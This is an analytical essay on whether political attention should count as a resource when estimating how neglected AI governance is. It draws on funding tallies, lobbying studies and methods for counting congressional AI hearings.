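# Measuring political attention as a resource in estimates of how neglected AI governance is

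## Neglectedness and political attention explained

Neglectedness describes how few resources a problem already receives. People who compare global problems use it to estimate how much one more dollar or worker would achieve. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Its members often cite neglectedness as a reason to work on the dangers of advanced AI.

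AI governance work is done through laws, regulators, company rules and international agreements. Estimates of how neglected it is usually add up grants and staff. But passing a law also takes committee time, a minister who cares about it and often some press coverage. These are together called political attention, and anyone making such an estimate has to decide whether to count it.

### Three ratios

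Holden Karnofsky devised the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project that became Open Philanthropy and now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into arithmetic in late 2014. His version underlies 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice. (80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".) Each factor is a ratio:

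- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra worker)

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, that the world spends $50 million a year on it, and that each 1% increase in spending solves a further 0.01% of it. An extra $1 million is a 2% increase, so it solves 0.02% of the problem and saves 200 lives. If the world already spent $500 million a year, the same $1 million would be a 0.2% increase and would save 20 lives. Importance and tractability are the same in both cases, so the tenfold drop comes entirely from the third ratio, the percentage increase in spending from each extra dollar.

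*Neglectedness*, a topic entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, defines the term as the amount of resources currently going to a problem. The ratio above is one divided by that amount, so a "highly neglected" problem is one that receives few resources and has a large ratio.

### Why fewer resources imply a higher return

The example assumed that a 1% increase buys the same slice of progress whether spending starts at $50 million or at $500 million. Economists would call this logarithmic returns. Write R for the resources already in use, S for the share of the problem solved, and k for a constant:

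S = k ln R + constant, so dS/dR = k/R

If solving the whole problem is worth V, an extra dollar is worth Vk/R, so marginal value is proportional to 1/R. Each doubling of resources makes the same progress as the last but costs twice as much. In the example, k is 0.01, so a doubling solves about 0.7% of the problem.

80,000 Hours argues that returns most likely do follow this shape, because people take the best opportunities first and leave worse ones for those who come later. It allows that returns might increase at very small scales. It also says that neglect is a good sign only if others ignore the problem for bad reasons, a condition that users of the framework sometimes forget. A small R is not a reason to work on a problem if experienced funders looked at it and left because nothing works.

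Critics within effective altruism have gone further, pointing out that the three ratios multiply to good done per dollar whatever the true returns are, because the terms cancel. The multiplication therefore proves nothing about neglected problems. Any prediction depends entirely on the claim that k stays constant as R grows, which may not hold for some problems. A vaccine that almost works is worth little, and some critics think the same is true of controlling advanced AI, since a nearly correct solution could still end in disaster. On that view, the thousandth researcher may matter as much as the first.

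80,000 Hours scores problems by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly removing 10% of it. Work can therefore be valuable long before the problem is solved, because it can raise the chance of success. That seems right, but it does not show that the chance rises with the logarithm of spending. For AI governance, the logarithm is best treated as a convenient assumption.

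The formula also works poorly as R approaches zero, because the value of the first dollar becomes infinite. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The EA Forum entry cites a 2020 post by Saulius Šimčikas, who pointed out that a cause can be too neglected, because starting work on an untouched problem carries setup costs.

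### Money and people

Counting the resources devoted to a problem requires defining the problem first. Catastrophic AI risk here means the risk that AI causes mass death, or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through systems acting against human intentions. This covers a terrorist who uses AI to engineer a virus, but not a hiring tool that discriminates. The same definition has to apply to every term in the calculation. 80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, and it is easy to make the mistake of dividing the scale of a global catastrophe by all spending on anything called AI ethics.

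The fullest recent tally of funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund last updated on November 1. It lists philanthropic funders individually, and the totals below are sums of its rows. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has also published its own figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The latest count of people that separates technical from other work dates from 2025. It estimates full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each of the research groups and policy organisations it covers.

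| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifund, 2025 | about $566 million | Philanthropic grants, technical and governance work together |
| Manifund, 2026 (expected) | about $1.85 billion | The same, largely from plans and projections |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | One funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | The same |
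| Staff, technical, 2025 | about 600 FTEs | 68 active organisations and research groups |
| Staff, non-technical, 2025 | about 500 FTEs | 45 organisations in governance, policy research, advocacy and forecasting |

None of the funding figures separates governance from technical research, so these sources do not show how much money goes to AI governance, the funding figure that matters most for estimating how neglected it is. In describing its total, Coefficient Giving lists technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations) but not policy, although the same post announces a new head of AI policy work in Washington.

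The 2026 total is also uncertain. Manifund warns that some money may appear in two rows, as when one funder gives through another. It lists the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million, an estimate that starts from $130 million or more in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising; by November the foundation had still not published a list of them. Another row, $100 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, is an upper limit for all of that funder's interests, including animal welfare. The 2025 total, by contrast, is too low, because Manifund took Coefficient's share from public grant lists and could not tell how much the unpublished grants came to. A list of grantmakers also leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and the core budgets of government institutes.

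The staff count misses people who work on these risks inside organisations that do not advertise themselves as AI safety groups, probably including many academics and staff at several Chinese institutes. It also overcounts staff at broad research centres where perhaps a quarter of them work on anything close to catastrophic risk. Compared with a 2022 count of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, the non-technical side has grown faster, though part of that growth may reflect better searching. The newer count is from 2025 and may already be out of date, because some organisations have been growing quickly. Coefficient Giving reports that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity, and Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months.

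80,000 Hours' scoring table converts such numbers into neglectedness scores, which fall by two points for each tenfold increase in resources. Expected philanthropic spending of $1.85 billion scores about 3.5, compared with about 4.5 for the 2025 figure. The 1,100 staff score close to 6. When the columns disagree, the guide's rule is to take the lowest score, since that is where most of the resources are, so the spending score applies here. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, an extra dollar in 2026 achieves about 30% of what it did in 2025. Such a large fall in one year is a reason to be wary of describing the field with a neglectedness figure from 2022 or 2023.

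The scoring table has a third column, for "active supporters", in which a million supporters indicate the same crowding as $100 million or 1,000 full-time staff. This column is the closest the framework comes to measuring politics, but it counts only people and leaves out hearings, bills and front-page coverage. 80,000 Hours also separates direct effort, by groups that consciously work on a problem, from indirect effort, by groups with other aims whose work happens to help. It usually scores only direct effort and accounts for indirect effort in the tractability estimate. If a parliamentary committee took up AI because its members worried about industrial policy, its work would presumably count as indirect effort and be left out of the neglectedness score.

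In practice, then, these totals normally leave out political attention. The exception is the 2025 staff count, which includes 85 people on government payrolls, about a sixth of its non-technical total: 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, 25 on the governance side of the UK AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Adding officials' time later as a separate item would count these people twice.

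### Attention and salience

Political attention is the limited time and agenda space that officials, legislatures, news media and the public give to an issue. A senator who spends two hours in a hearing on AI cannot spend those hours on farm subsidies, whether she came to argue for regulation or against it.

Political attention therefore has to be measured separately from political position. *The Comparative Agendas Project* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman 2019) describes a network of scholars who classify government activities in more than a dozen countries by subject, and deliberately do not classify them as left or right. Its example is a bill that replaces a minimum wage with a lower one. A coder can easily see that the bill concerns wages, but could mistake it for a left-wing measure without knowing the previous minimum. Similarly, a bill "on frontier AI" might impose safety tests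 or forbid the states to impose them.

Salience, a related idea, is how prominent and important an issue is to people, as distinct from what they think should be done about it. AI is equally salient to two voters who both rank it among the country's three biggest problems, even if one wants development to stop and the other fears that China will develop advanced AI first. Salience also doesn't translate directly into time on an agenda. A parliament can spend little time on an issue that has worried voters for years, and a committee can spend months on a subject that most voters have never heard of.

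### Why attention is scarce

In the classic account of this scarcity, the economist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. More reports and briefings on AI do not help a minister who has no time to read them. Simon also held that people can think about only a little at once and tend to take up demanding questions one at a time.

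Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner applied the idea of limited attention to government, most fully in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). A government can partly overcome this limit by dividing the work. Committees and agencies handle hundreds of subjects in parallel, each with its own specialists, and most policy stays with them for years. But large changes usually need action by the full legislature, the cabinet or the head of government, who can consider only a few subjects at a time. Because governments cannot identify and tackle every problem at once, Baumgartner and colleagues study which issues they take up.

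If a committee has 40 hearing days a year and its chair gives six of them to AI, she has six fewer for subjects such as pensions or trade. She cannot borrow days from next year or raise them from a donor. Funding can grow much faster. Coefficient Giving went from $351 million to a planned $1 billion or more within a year, but no legislature could triple its sitting hours that quickly.

The supply of political attention can grow somewhat. Legislatures can hire staff and create subcommittees, and Jones and Baumgartner traced how attention spread over time from a few core issues to many other fields of policy. But the top of the agenda still has room for few issues, and a new one gets there mostly by displacing an old one, usually suddenly. Punctuated equilibrium, the theory Baumgartner and Jones built on these data, describes long stretches in which attention to an issue barely changes, broken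 by short bursts in which everyone takes it up together. This is a problem for a measure that depends on R, because a count of hearings from the months after an AI accident could be several times the count from the year before, even if the number of officials who follow the subject between crises had not changed.

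## Deciding whether attention counts as a resource

An estimate of neglectedness can treat a hearing on AI in four ways. It can count the hearing as a resource, like a grant, so that more hearings make the field less neglected. It can count it as something that makes grants more productive, or as a result that earlier grants paid for. It can also leave the hearing out of the neglectedness term and use it as evidence about tractability. Depending on the choice, the estimated value of an extra dollar can be a quarter of the original figure or double it, for the same money and hearings.

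### Attention as an input

The best reason to count attention alongside money is that either can often produce the same work. A think tank with $1 million can hire analysts to compare ways of reporting AI accidents, but a parliamentary committee can also have its own staff make the comparison, call experts and publish the result. Once the committee has done so, the think tank's report adds little. An estimate that counted only money would miss the committee's work and might lead a donor to pay to repeat it.

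Economists would call money and attention substitutes in this case, because more of one lowers the value of adding the other. Let R be money, A attention, and k the number of dollars that would do the same work as one unit of attention. (This k is an exchange rate, unrelated to the constant k in the earlier formula.) With logarithmic returns:

value = ln(R + kA), so an extra dollar is worth 1/(R + kA)

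If R is $100 million and there is no attention, an extra dollar is worth 1/100, with resources measured in millions of dollars. Adding attention worth $300 million reduces that to 1/400, a quarter as much, which lowers the field's score on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale by about 1.2 points.

This result is very sensitive to k. An extra dollar keeps 77% of its value if the attention is worth $30 million, but about 3% if the attention is worth $3 billion. The result also depends on the amount of funding. With the $1.85 billion in philanthropic grants that Manifund expects for 2026, $300 million of attention lowers the value of the next dollar by only 14%.

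Adding R and kA also assumes that enough money could replace attention completely. That can't be right for legislation, because donors can't vote on bills.

### Attention as a complement

A law needs a workable text and people with the power to pass it. A well-drafted bill will not pass without a sponsor, and a worried minister who has no proposal to work from may pass something useless. On this view, money and attention are complements, so more of one makes adding the other more valuable.

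A formula for this comes from the comments on *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' framework. A commenter from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as funding^0.5 × talent^0.5, since new funding can raise the value of the next recruit if no new staff have come with it. Putting attention in place of talent gives:

value = √(R·A), so an extra dollar is worth ½√(A/R)

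If money (R) and attention (A) are both 100, an extra dollar is worth 0.5. If attention quadruples to 400, the value of an extra dollar doubles to 1. If attention is zero, an extra dollar is worth nothing, however little money the field has.

Under this formula, the growth in philanthropic spending expected for 2026 also lowers the value of an extra dollar by less. If attention stays the same, an extra dollar is worth 55% of its 2025 value, compared with about 30% when only money counts. If attention grows as fast as spending, the value doesn't fall.

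But the two formulas also differ in their returns to scale. The substitutes formula has logarithmic returns, whereas √(R·A) doubles when money and attention both double. If value is instead the logarithm of the combined resource, ln √(R·A), an extra dollar is worth 1/(2R), which doesn't depend on A. Attention makes each dollar more productive, but it also makes the field more crowded, and the two effects cancel exactly.

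| Assumption | Value | Worth of an extra dollar | Effect of attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes, logarithmic returns | ln(R + kA) | 1/(R + kA) | $300 million of attention on top of $100 million of money cuts it to a quarter |
| Complements, constant returns overall | √(R·A) | ½√(A/R) | Four times the attention doubles it |
| Complements, logarithmic returns | ln √(R·A) | 1/(2R) | None |

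Anyone who accepts the usual logarithmic assumption and also thinks that money and attention combine in this way should therefore leave attention out.

### Evidence from lobbying in Brussels

Research on lobbying gives some idea of which assumption is closer to the truth. Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, surveyed 183 lobbyists who had worked on 41 European Union policy issues. They classed a group as influential on an issue if the group thought so itself and at least one other group agreed. Their regression gives these probabilities of being influential:

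| Media coverage of the issue | Group with 1 staff member | Group with 50 staff members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 3% | 70% |
| High | 25% | 7% |

Their explanation is that officials need expert information on issues that get little attention, and producing it takes paid staff. On prominent issues, officials care more about what the public will accept, which a small group can tell them cheaply. The financial transaction tax, a proposed levy on trades in shares and other assets, drew heavy coverage. A debt and development network with five staff influenced it, while a savings banks' association with more than 30 staff in Brussels did not.

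For large groups, coverage behaved like a substitute for staff, because it removed the advantage of having more of them. But a group with one employee was eight times as likely to have influence when coverage was high, which looks more like a complement. The non-technical organisations in the 2025 count of AI safety staff average about 11 people each, so many of them are probably closer in size to the small groups.

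The numbers should be read with some caution. Journalists do not choose issues at random and may cover the ones where small campaigns are already doing well. The survey also measured reputations for influence, and a group can have great influence over a law that changes little.

*The people versus the money* (2024) examined public agreement instead of press coverage, using a sample with the same numbers of issues and survey responses. Public support raised a group's influence only if the group had more than about 20 staff in Brussels, and an extra employee helped only if at least half the public shared the group's position, as we would expect if staff and public support were complements. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, which covers six issues, also found that groups with more money and with public opinion on their side were more likely to get their way,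 but this could be true even if money and support each helped separately.

Neither result covers political attention as a whole. Officials were already working on all 41 issues, including those with little press coverage, so the research compares issues with more and less coverage and cannot show what happens when officials ignore a subject. I think the evidence shows only that press coverage can replace some of what money does, while public agreement seems to need money behind it.

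### Attention as an output

Many advocacy groups spend money to win attention. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, argues that extra effort in AI governance does more good through advocacy than through research, and that people should judge such work by "minds moved". It notes that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did. Its author runs a think tank that does such advocacy, so he has a stake in the conclusion. If attention is what the money buys, treating attention as an input gives an odd result.

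Suppose a field has $100 million and no attention, and a donor spends another $2 million persuading a parliament to open an inquiry worth $20 million at the exchange rate k. If only money counts, an extra dollar is now worth 2% less than before the campaign. If the inquiry counts too, the dollar is worth 18% less. Counting attention therefore makes the field look less attractive to the next donor when a campaign is more successful.

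*Against neglectedness* makes a similar complaint about 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change, which listed US government spending of about $8 billion a year among the arguments against working on the problem. An entrepreneur would be unlikely to treat large new investment in an industry as a reason to stay out of it.

I don't think this objection defeats the input treatment. Neglectedness describes what the next dollar can do, regardless of what earlier dollars achieved. Once a charity has given every household in a district a mosquito net, another net there does little good, but this is no criticism of the charity. Similarly, if the inquiry really does $20 million worth of work, the 18% fall is correct, but it shouldn't be read as a judgment of the campaign.

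Attention is also a poor final measure of success. Advocates want hearings because hearings might lead to rules, but a group could win more hearings every year without any rule following. A funder reviewing a past grant can reasonably count attention as an output, but only to the extent that it raised the chance of a policy that reduces the risk.

### Attention as evidence about tractability

Other people's interest in a problem may reveal something that a donor has missed. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* (2018) sets this out in a simple model:

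impact = (P + u) ln r, so an extra dollar is worth (P + u)/r

Here r is the resources others have committed, P is the problem's importance and tractability as the donor sees them, and u is whatever the donor has failed to see. If others choose problems at random, u is zero on average and halving r doubles the value of a dollar. But if others are well informed and share the donor's values, they will have put more into problems where u is high. In the extreme case, they shift their money until every funded problem offers the same return, so neglectedness does not predict returns among those problems.

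Suppose P is 10 and legislators' interest in AI raises r from 100 to 200. The value of an extra dollar falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If the same interest convinces the donor that the problem is twice as tractable as she had thought, u becomes 10 and the extra dollar is worth 0.10 again.

How much the legislators' interest should convince her depends on why they became interested. They may have responded to a scandal, to a party leader or to the prospect of a data centre in their district. None of these is much evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. They are better evidence about tractability, because an adviser with a good amendment can do more if a committee already has a bill to amend.

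The same essay recommends looking for problems that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, such as different values. Such reasons are common in politics. For example, a legislator may ignore a risk because none of her constituents has suffered from it yet, so her lack of interest is weak evidence that work on it would fail.

This treatment fits 80,000 Hours' practice of accounting for indirect effort under tractability. But nobody has a rule for converting a number of hearings into a tractability score, so it depends more on judgement than adding dollars does. An estimator who uses it should also leave out of R any hearings already counted under tractability.

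### When a lack of attention is a bad sign

The usual advice to look for neglected problems is weakest where nobody is paying attention at all. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), Šimčikas describes looking into the treatment of baitfish and at first seeing it as an advantage that apparently nobody worked on it. He later noticed that this also meant there was no existing knowledge to build on, everyone in a new organisation would be a beginner, and potential supporters had never heard of the problem. The political equivalent is a subject with no official responsible for it, no committee that sees it as its business and no journalist who understands it.

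Some readers replied that these costs already belong in tractability, since a small increase in resources would solve very little of the problem. Šimčikas agreed with the definition but found the framework confusing for new causes and preferred to think directly about what he could achieve. Another reader suggested that the answer depends on the size of the investment, since setup costs might use up a $50,000 grant but not a $5 million one. That seems right, so a neglectedness figure for an ignored policy is of little use without the size of the planned grant. Existing skills and contacts can also lower setup costs. Šimčikas thought that animal advocates' experience with legislators would carry over to work on baitfish, and people who have lobbied on data protection could presumably use their contacts in work on AI.

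Momentum is a more serious difficulty. *Neglectedness is overrated*, a 2025 post, argues that political causes often gain from crowding in, where each new supporter makes the next one easier to attract and the cause harder to ignore. Its main example is the abolition of slavery, which came through broad coalitions. The post speculates that neglectedness is a good sign for charitable donations and a bad one for political action. Donny Feng, writing in April 2026, suggests that returns might rise this way because passing legislation takes a large investment before it yields anything, and because standards such as AI safety laws work better as more places adopt them. He expects most fields to follow an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then fast growth, then diminishing returns.

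Winning one more vote can become more valuable as support for a bill grows, then less valuable once the bill is safe. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 101 members, and each of the other 100 members independently has a 40% chance of voting yes. One more vote then decides the outcome about 1% of the time. If campaigners raise everyone's chance to 50%, one more vote is decisive about 8% of the time, so the same effort to win it is worth about eight times as much. At 60%, it is decisive only about 1% of the time again. Real members follow parties and each other, so the actual numbers would differ.

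*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a 2025 draft, replies that the three ratios can accommodate such a curve, including setup costs. But a donor who uses neglectedness as a shortcut still has to know which part of the curve the field is on. I think a commenter on *Neglectedness is overrated* made the better reply. Time, money and emotional energy are limited, so anyone who wants to join a popular cause needs a specific reason to think extra support would speed it up. For an AI bill, a reason might be that it is three votes short in committee, but a general sense that AI is in the news would not be enough.

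A solution can also be neglected when the problem it addresses is crowded. *Against neglectedness* counted 76 animal charities based in the United Kingdom on a Wikipedia list and found only four that appeared to focus on factory farming, which its author considers by far the most important near-term animal issue. Counting all spending on animal welfare would hide this gap. Similarly, a parliament could hold thirty hearings on AI and spend less than an hour on how companies should report dangerous incidents. An estimate of how neglected incident reporting is should exclude most of those hearings.

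When many capable people work on a problem and all of them avoid one solution, they may have tried it or seen why it would fail. An unused solution therefore needs more explanation in a crowded field than in an empty one. Sometimes the explanation is mundane, such as two ministries each treating the solution as the other's responsibility.

### Whether the arguments justify the attention

Some critics think AI risk already gets more attention than it deserves. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points to the international summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, and California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. He argues that this much concern needs an argument strong enough to justify it, and that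 one of the two leading arguments for existential risk from AI falls short.

The argument Thorstad examines starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. He accepts that power is useful, but points out that money would also help him achieve many of his goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank because he cares about other things. To show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that many systems would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor a leading mathematical result establishes this.

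Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, refused when he asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research. This refusal is weak evidence about how more capable systems would behave when working alone for long periods. His paper also leaves aside catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI. Even so, his challenge to the power-seeking argument deserves an answer from anyone who takes the scale of the problem for granted.

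His objection belongs under importance in the framework. If the chance of catastrophe is a tenth of what an estimator assumed, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much under all of the formulas above, but the field is as neglected as before. His view also counts against using political interest as evidence that the risk is real, since he thinks there is more interest than the arguments justify.

By contrast, Chatham House, a London think tank, describes AI as still "a peripheral concern to decision-makers", though it expects this to change within 24 months. Both accounts could be right, because a few summits and bills may be a lot of attention relative to the strength of one argument but very little relative to everything else governments do.

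### Which treatment to use

A donor should start with what the grant would pay for. If it would pay for a campaign to get AI into newspapers or onto committee agendas, existing attention has already achieved part of the campaign's aim, so the substitutes formula fits. If it would pay for legal drafting or technical advice, someone in government has to be ready to use the work, so officials' attention is a complement. But the Brussels evidence suggests that press coverage can reduce the influence of groups whose strength is expertise. A donor may therefore need two estimates for the same field, and a sudden rise in official interest could be a reason to spend less on campaigns and more on legal drafting.

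For choosing which policy to work on, attention is most useful as evidence about tractability. The estimate should cover the particular policy rather than AI in general. A good candidate is a measure that few people are working on, in an area where officials have already started to act. Some of those officials would be worth asking, before committing to the measure, why nobody has taken it up.

Someone deciding whether to enter the field should measure neglectedness in money and people, and treat attention as a modest influence on tractability. Feng points out that talent takes time to develop while money can move quickly. A student who starts training during a burst of interest in AI may finish after the interest has passed, so average attention over several years is a better guide for her than the number of hearings this spring.

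## Counting hearings, speeches and ministerial statements

Researchers can start measuring political attention with a legislature's own records. Hearings, debates and ministers' statements leave transcripts with dates and names, so researchers can count them for any year. But the total depends heavily on the counting rules, and changing those rules can alter it more than a year of real events does.

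### Six steps

A count that others can check and repeat takes six steps:

1. Choose the venue, such as committee hearings in the US Congress or debates in the House of Commons.
2. Fix the unit, which could be a hearing, a witness, an hour of testimony, a speech or a written question.
3. Collect every item from that venue for the whole period, on all subjects.
4. Give each item a topic code by written rules.
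5. Ask a second person to code a sample without seeing the first person's answers, and measure how often the two agree.
6. Report both the number of AI items and their share of everything collected.

Calculating AI's share of hearings requires collecting all hearings, including those on unrelated subjects such as fisheries. Suppose a legislature holds 1,000 hearings one year, 20 of them on AI. The next year, which is an election year, it holds only 600, 15 of them on AI. The number of AI hearings falls by a quarter, but their share rises from 2% to 2.5%.

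Anyone estimating neglectedness who treats hearings as an input alongside money needs the number of hearings, since 15 hearings are a smaller input than 20. The share of all hearings that were about AI is better evidence about tractability, because a higher share means that members gave AI more of the time they had.

The result also depends on the unit counted. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines a series on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The series can be counted as six hearings, 21 witnesses or 15 hours of recorded testimony. If twice as many witnesses had testified in the same 15 hours, the witness count would have doubled even though senators spent no more time on AI. Hours therefore come closest to measuring political attention in the sense used here. But timing recordings is slow, so hearing days are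 a reasonable compromise.

### The Comparative Agendas Project's codes

The Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* already gives detailed rules for step 4. It divides policy into 21 major topics and 220 subtopics, and each subtopic belongs to a single major topic. Job training, for example, is subtopic 502, under labour.

The American branch of the project applies these rules to congressional hearings going back to 1946. The *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023) assigns each hearing exactly one content code, so the topics' shares add up to 100% and researchers can follow a subject across decades.

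AI fits this scheme badly, because the codes describe fields of policy and AI is a technology that affects most of them. Hearings on AI could easily end up in six different places:

| Subject of the hearing | Likely subtopic |
| --- | --- |
| Companies training AI on people's private records | 208, right to privacy |
| Retraining workers whom AI has displaced | 502, employment training |
| AI-generated sexual images of children | 1207, child abuse |
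| Fraud with cloned voices | 1202, white-collar crime, which includes cyber-crime |
| AI companies' use of novels and songs | 1522, copyrights and patents |
| Buying autonomous weapons | 1610, military procurement |

A researcher who looked only at hearings on science and technology would miss all six. The Comparative Agendas Project advises anyone tracing a particular issue to also read the case summaries in related and general subtopics.

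Researchers can solve this simply by keeping the topic code and adding a yes-or-no label for AI. AI's share of the agenda is then the number of hearings labelled "yes" divided by the total number of hearings, and the topic codes show which policies members had in mind. A second label can record the type of risk, since none of the six subjects in the table has much to do with AI causing mass death or escaping human control.

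The hearings data may also be incomplete for the most recent two years, because the published volumes behind the dataset appear late. Congress left many other hearings unpublished at the time they were held. Only 21,736 of the 28,679 Senate hearings in the publisher's records, about three quarters, originally appeared in print. Defence and foreign affairs are among the worst affected topics, which is a problem for research on AI and national security. Jones and colleagues recommend using percentages rather than counts to trace changes in attention, partly to adjust for such gaps. Closed briefings are even harder to trace than unpublished hearings.

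### Keywords, human coders and language models

Researchers can find and code items about AI by searching for keywords, by reading the items themselves, or by having a language model read them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest of the Stanford University institute's yearly statistical reports, uses each of these methods for different records.

For US state laws, the team mainly searches for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the final text. Anyone can repeat such a search, but it misses laws that use another term and includes laws that barely concern AI. The 2025 edition's examples of state laws include a Massachusetts act that spends $1.26 billion on information technology. Only $25 million of that, or 2%, goes to bringing AI and machine learning into state government.

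For congressional hearings, the team searches titles and descriptions for words such as "algorithm", "automation" and "generative AI". People then check that AI was the hearing's central focus. This removes false matches, but it would also exclude a three-hour hearing on nuclear weapons in which members spent an hour on AI.

Language models do more of the work for national laws in the G20 countries. Stanford HAI describes a process run with Digital Policy Alert, an organisation that tracks digital regulation:

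- An AI agent searches legislative websites in each country's language and collects pages that seem to contain laws.
- Google's Gemini model decides whether each text is AI-relevant legislation and what type of document it is.
- A second pass extracts details such as the sectors affected and the law's objectives.
- A third pass copies out the passages that support these decisions, so that a person can check them.

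The AI Index team then reviews the results by hand. Researchers could use a similar process to sort parliamentary speeches, since there are far too many for most teams to read.

Switching methods can change the results a great deal. The 2025 edition, which relied on the phrase "artificial intelligence", credited the United States with 27 AI laws from 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition gives 25 from 2016 to 2025, although it covers an extra year. Russia tied with Portugal for second place with 20 laws in the earlier edition, but had "very few, if any" in the later one. The two series therefore shouldn't be joined. The differences don't show how accurate Gemini is, because the team changed its definition of an AI law at the same time.

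Neither the hearings codebook nor the AI Index's account of its methods reports how often coders agreed. Anyone who relies on their data should therefore recode a sample and take care in measuring agreement when the subject is rare.

Suppose two people each read 200 hearing summaries and each marks 10 as being about AI, but only six of these are the same. They agree on 192 of the 200, or 96%, which sounds excellent. Yet they agree on fewer than half of the 14 hearings that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance:

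κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder says yes 5% of the time, so they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of the summaries by chance. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers often aim for about 0.8.

A language model needs a different test. Running it twice and comparing the answers shows only that it is consistent, and it could be consistently wrong. People should instead check a sample of what it accepted and a sample of what it rejected. The first gives its precision, the proportion of accepted items that really are about AI. Together they give its recall, the proportion of all AI items that it found. A researcher can then correct the total:

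estimated number of AI items = items found × precision ÷ recall

If the model accepts 50 hearings with 80% precision and 70% recall, the best estimate of the number of relevant hearings is about 57. The samples used to measure precision and recall need redoing whenever the model changes, since a new version may classify borderline hearings differently.

A sensible method for most estimates is to gather candidates with a broad keyword search, sort them with a language model, and have two people code the samples by hand. Hand coding everything is still feasible for Congress, which holds dozens of AI hearings each year.

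### AI hearings in Congress

Under its rules for hearings, Stanford HAI counts 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The count rose more than sevenfold from 2022 to 2023, just after generative AI tools reached a wide public. This looks like one of the sudden bursts that punctuated equilibrium predicts. Attention stayed high afterwards, though the 2025 count was 22% below the 2023 peak.

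Attention to AI looks more modest in congressional committee reports. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 136 mentions of AI in House and Senate committee reports during the 2023–24 Congress, up 84% from the previous Congress.

The full witness series contains 425 appearances at 107 hearings, or about four per hearing. At that rate, the 102 witnesses in 2025 would have appeared at roughly 26 hearings. (The appendix dates the end of the period to January 30, 2025, presumably a misprint for 2026, since the series has a figure for 2025.)

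The AI Index does not give AI's share of all hearings, but an older study allows a rough estimate. In *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) coded 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, which they put at more than a third of the total. Congress therefore held fewer than about 1,640 hearings a year on average over that period. If it held 1,600 in 2025, the 26 on AI were 1.6% of them. If it held 1,000, they were 2.6%. In either case, AI was still a small part of the agenda, even though the number of witnesses had risen twentyfold since 2017.

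The AI Index also records whom the witnesses represented:

| Witnesses' sector | 115th Congress (2017–18) | 119th Congress (from 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Academia | 26% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Other, including civil society and nonprofits | 26% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although its own chart puts "other" one point higher. The early percentages are also based on few people, with only five witnesses in 2017. Even so, industry's share grew a lot, which is relevant to the direction in which hearings push policy. Companies may support some safety rules and oppose others, so nobody can tell from the number of witnesses whether a hearing helped or hindered measures against catastrophic risk.

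The witnesses fall into 12 subject areas, none of which is catastrophic risk. The largest are general AI governance, with 113 witnesses, and national security and defence, with 74. Finance and economic policy has 39, nearly all of them in the House. The others are research and innovation, government modernisation, user risks and rights, privacy and law, education and the workforce, health, industry and commerce, transport, and energy.

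A witness who warned that AI might escape human control would probably fall under general governance, and one who discussed AI-designed viruses under national security or health. General governance and national security together account for 44% of all witnesses. That is a generous upper limit for testimony on catastrophic risk under those two headings, because it counts every witness there, including any who spoke only about other subjects, such as procurement or competition with China. Finding the true figure would require reading the transcripts.

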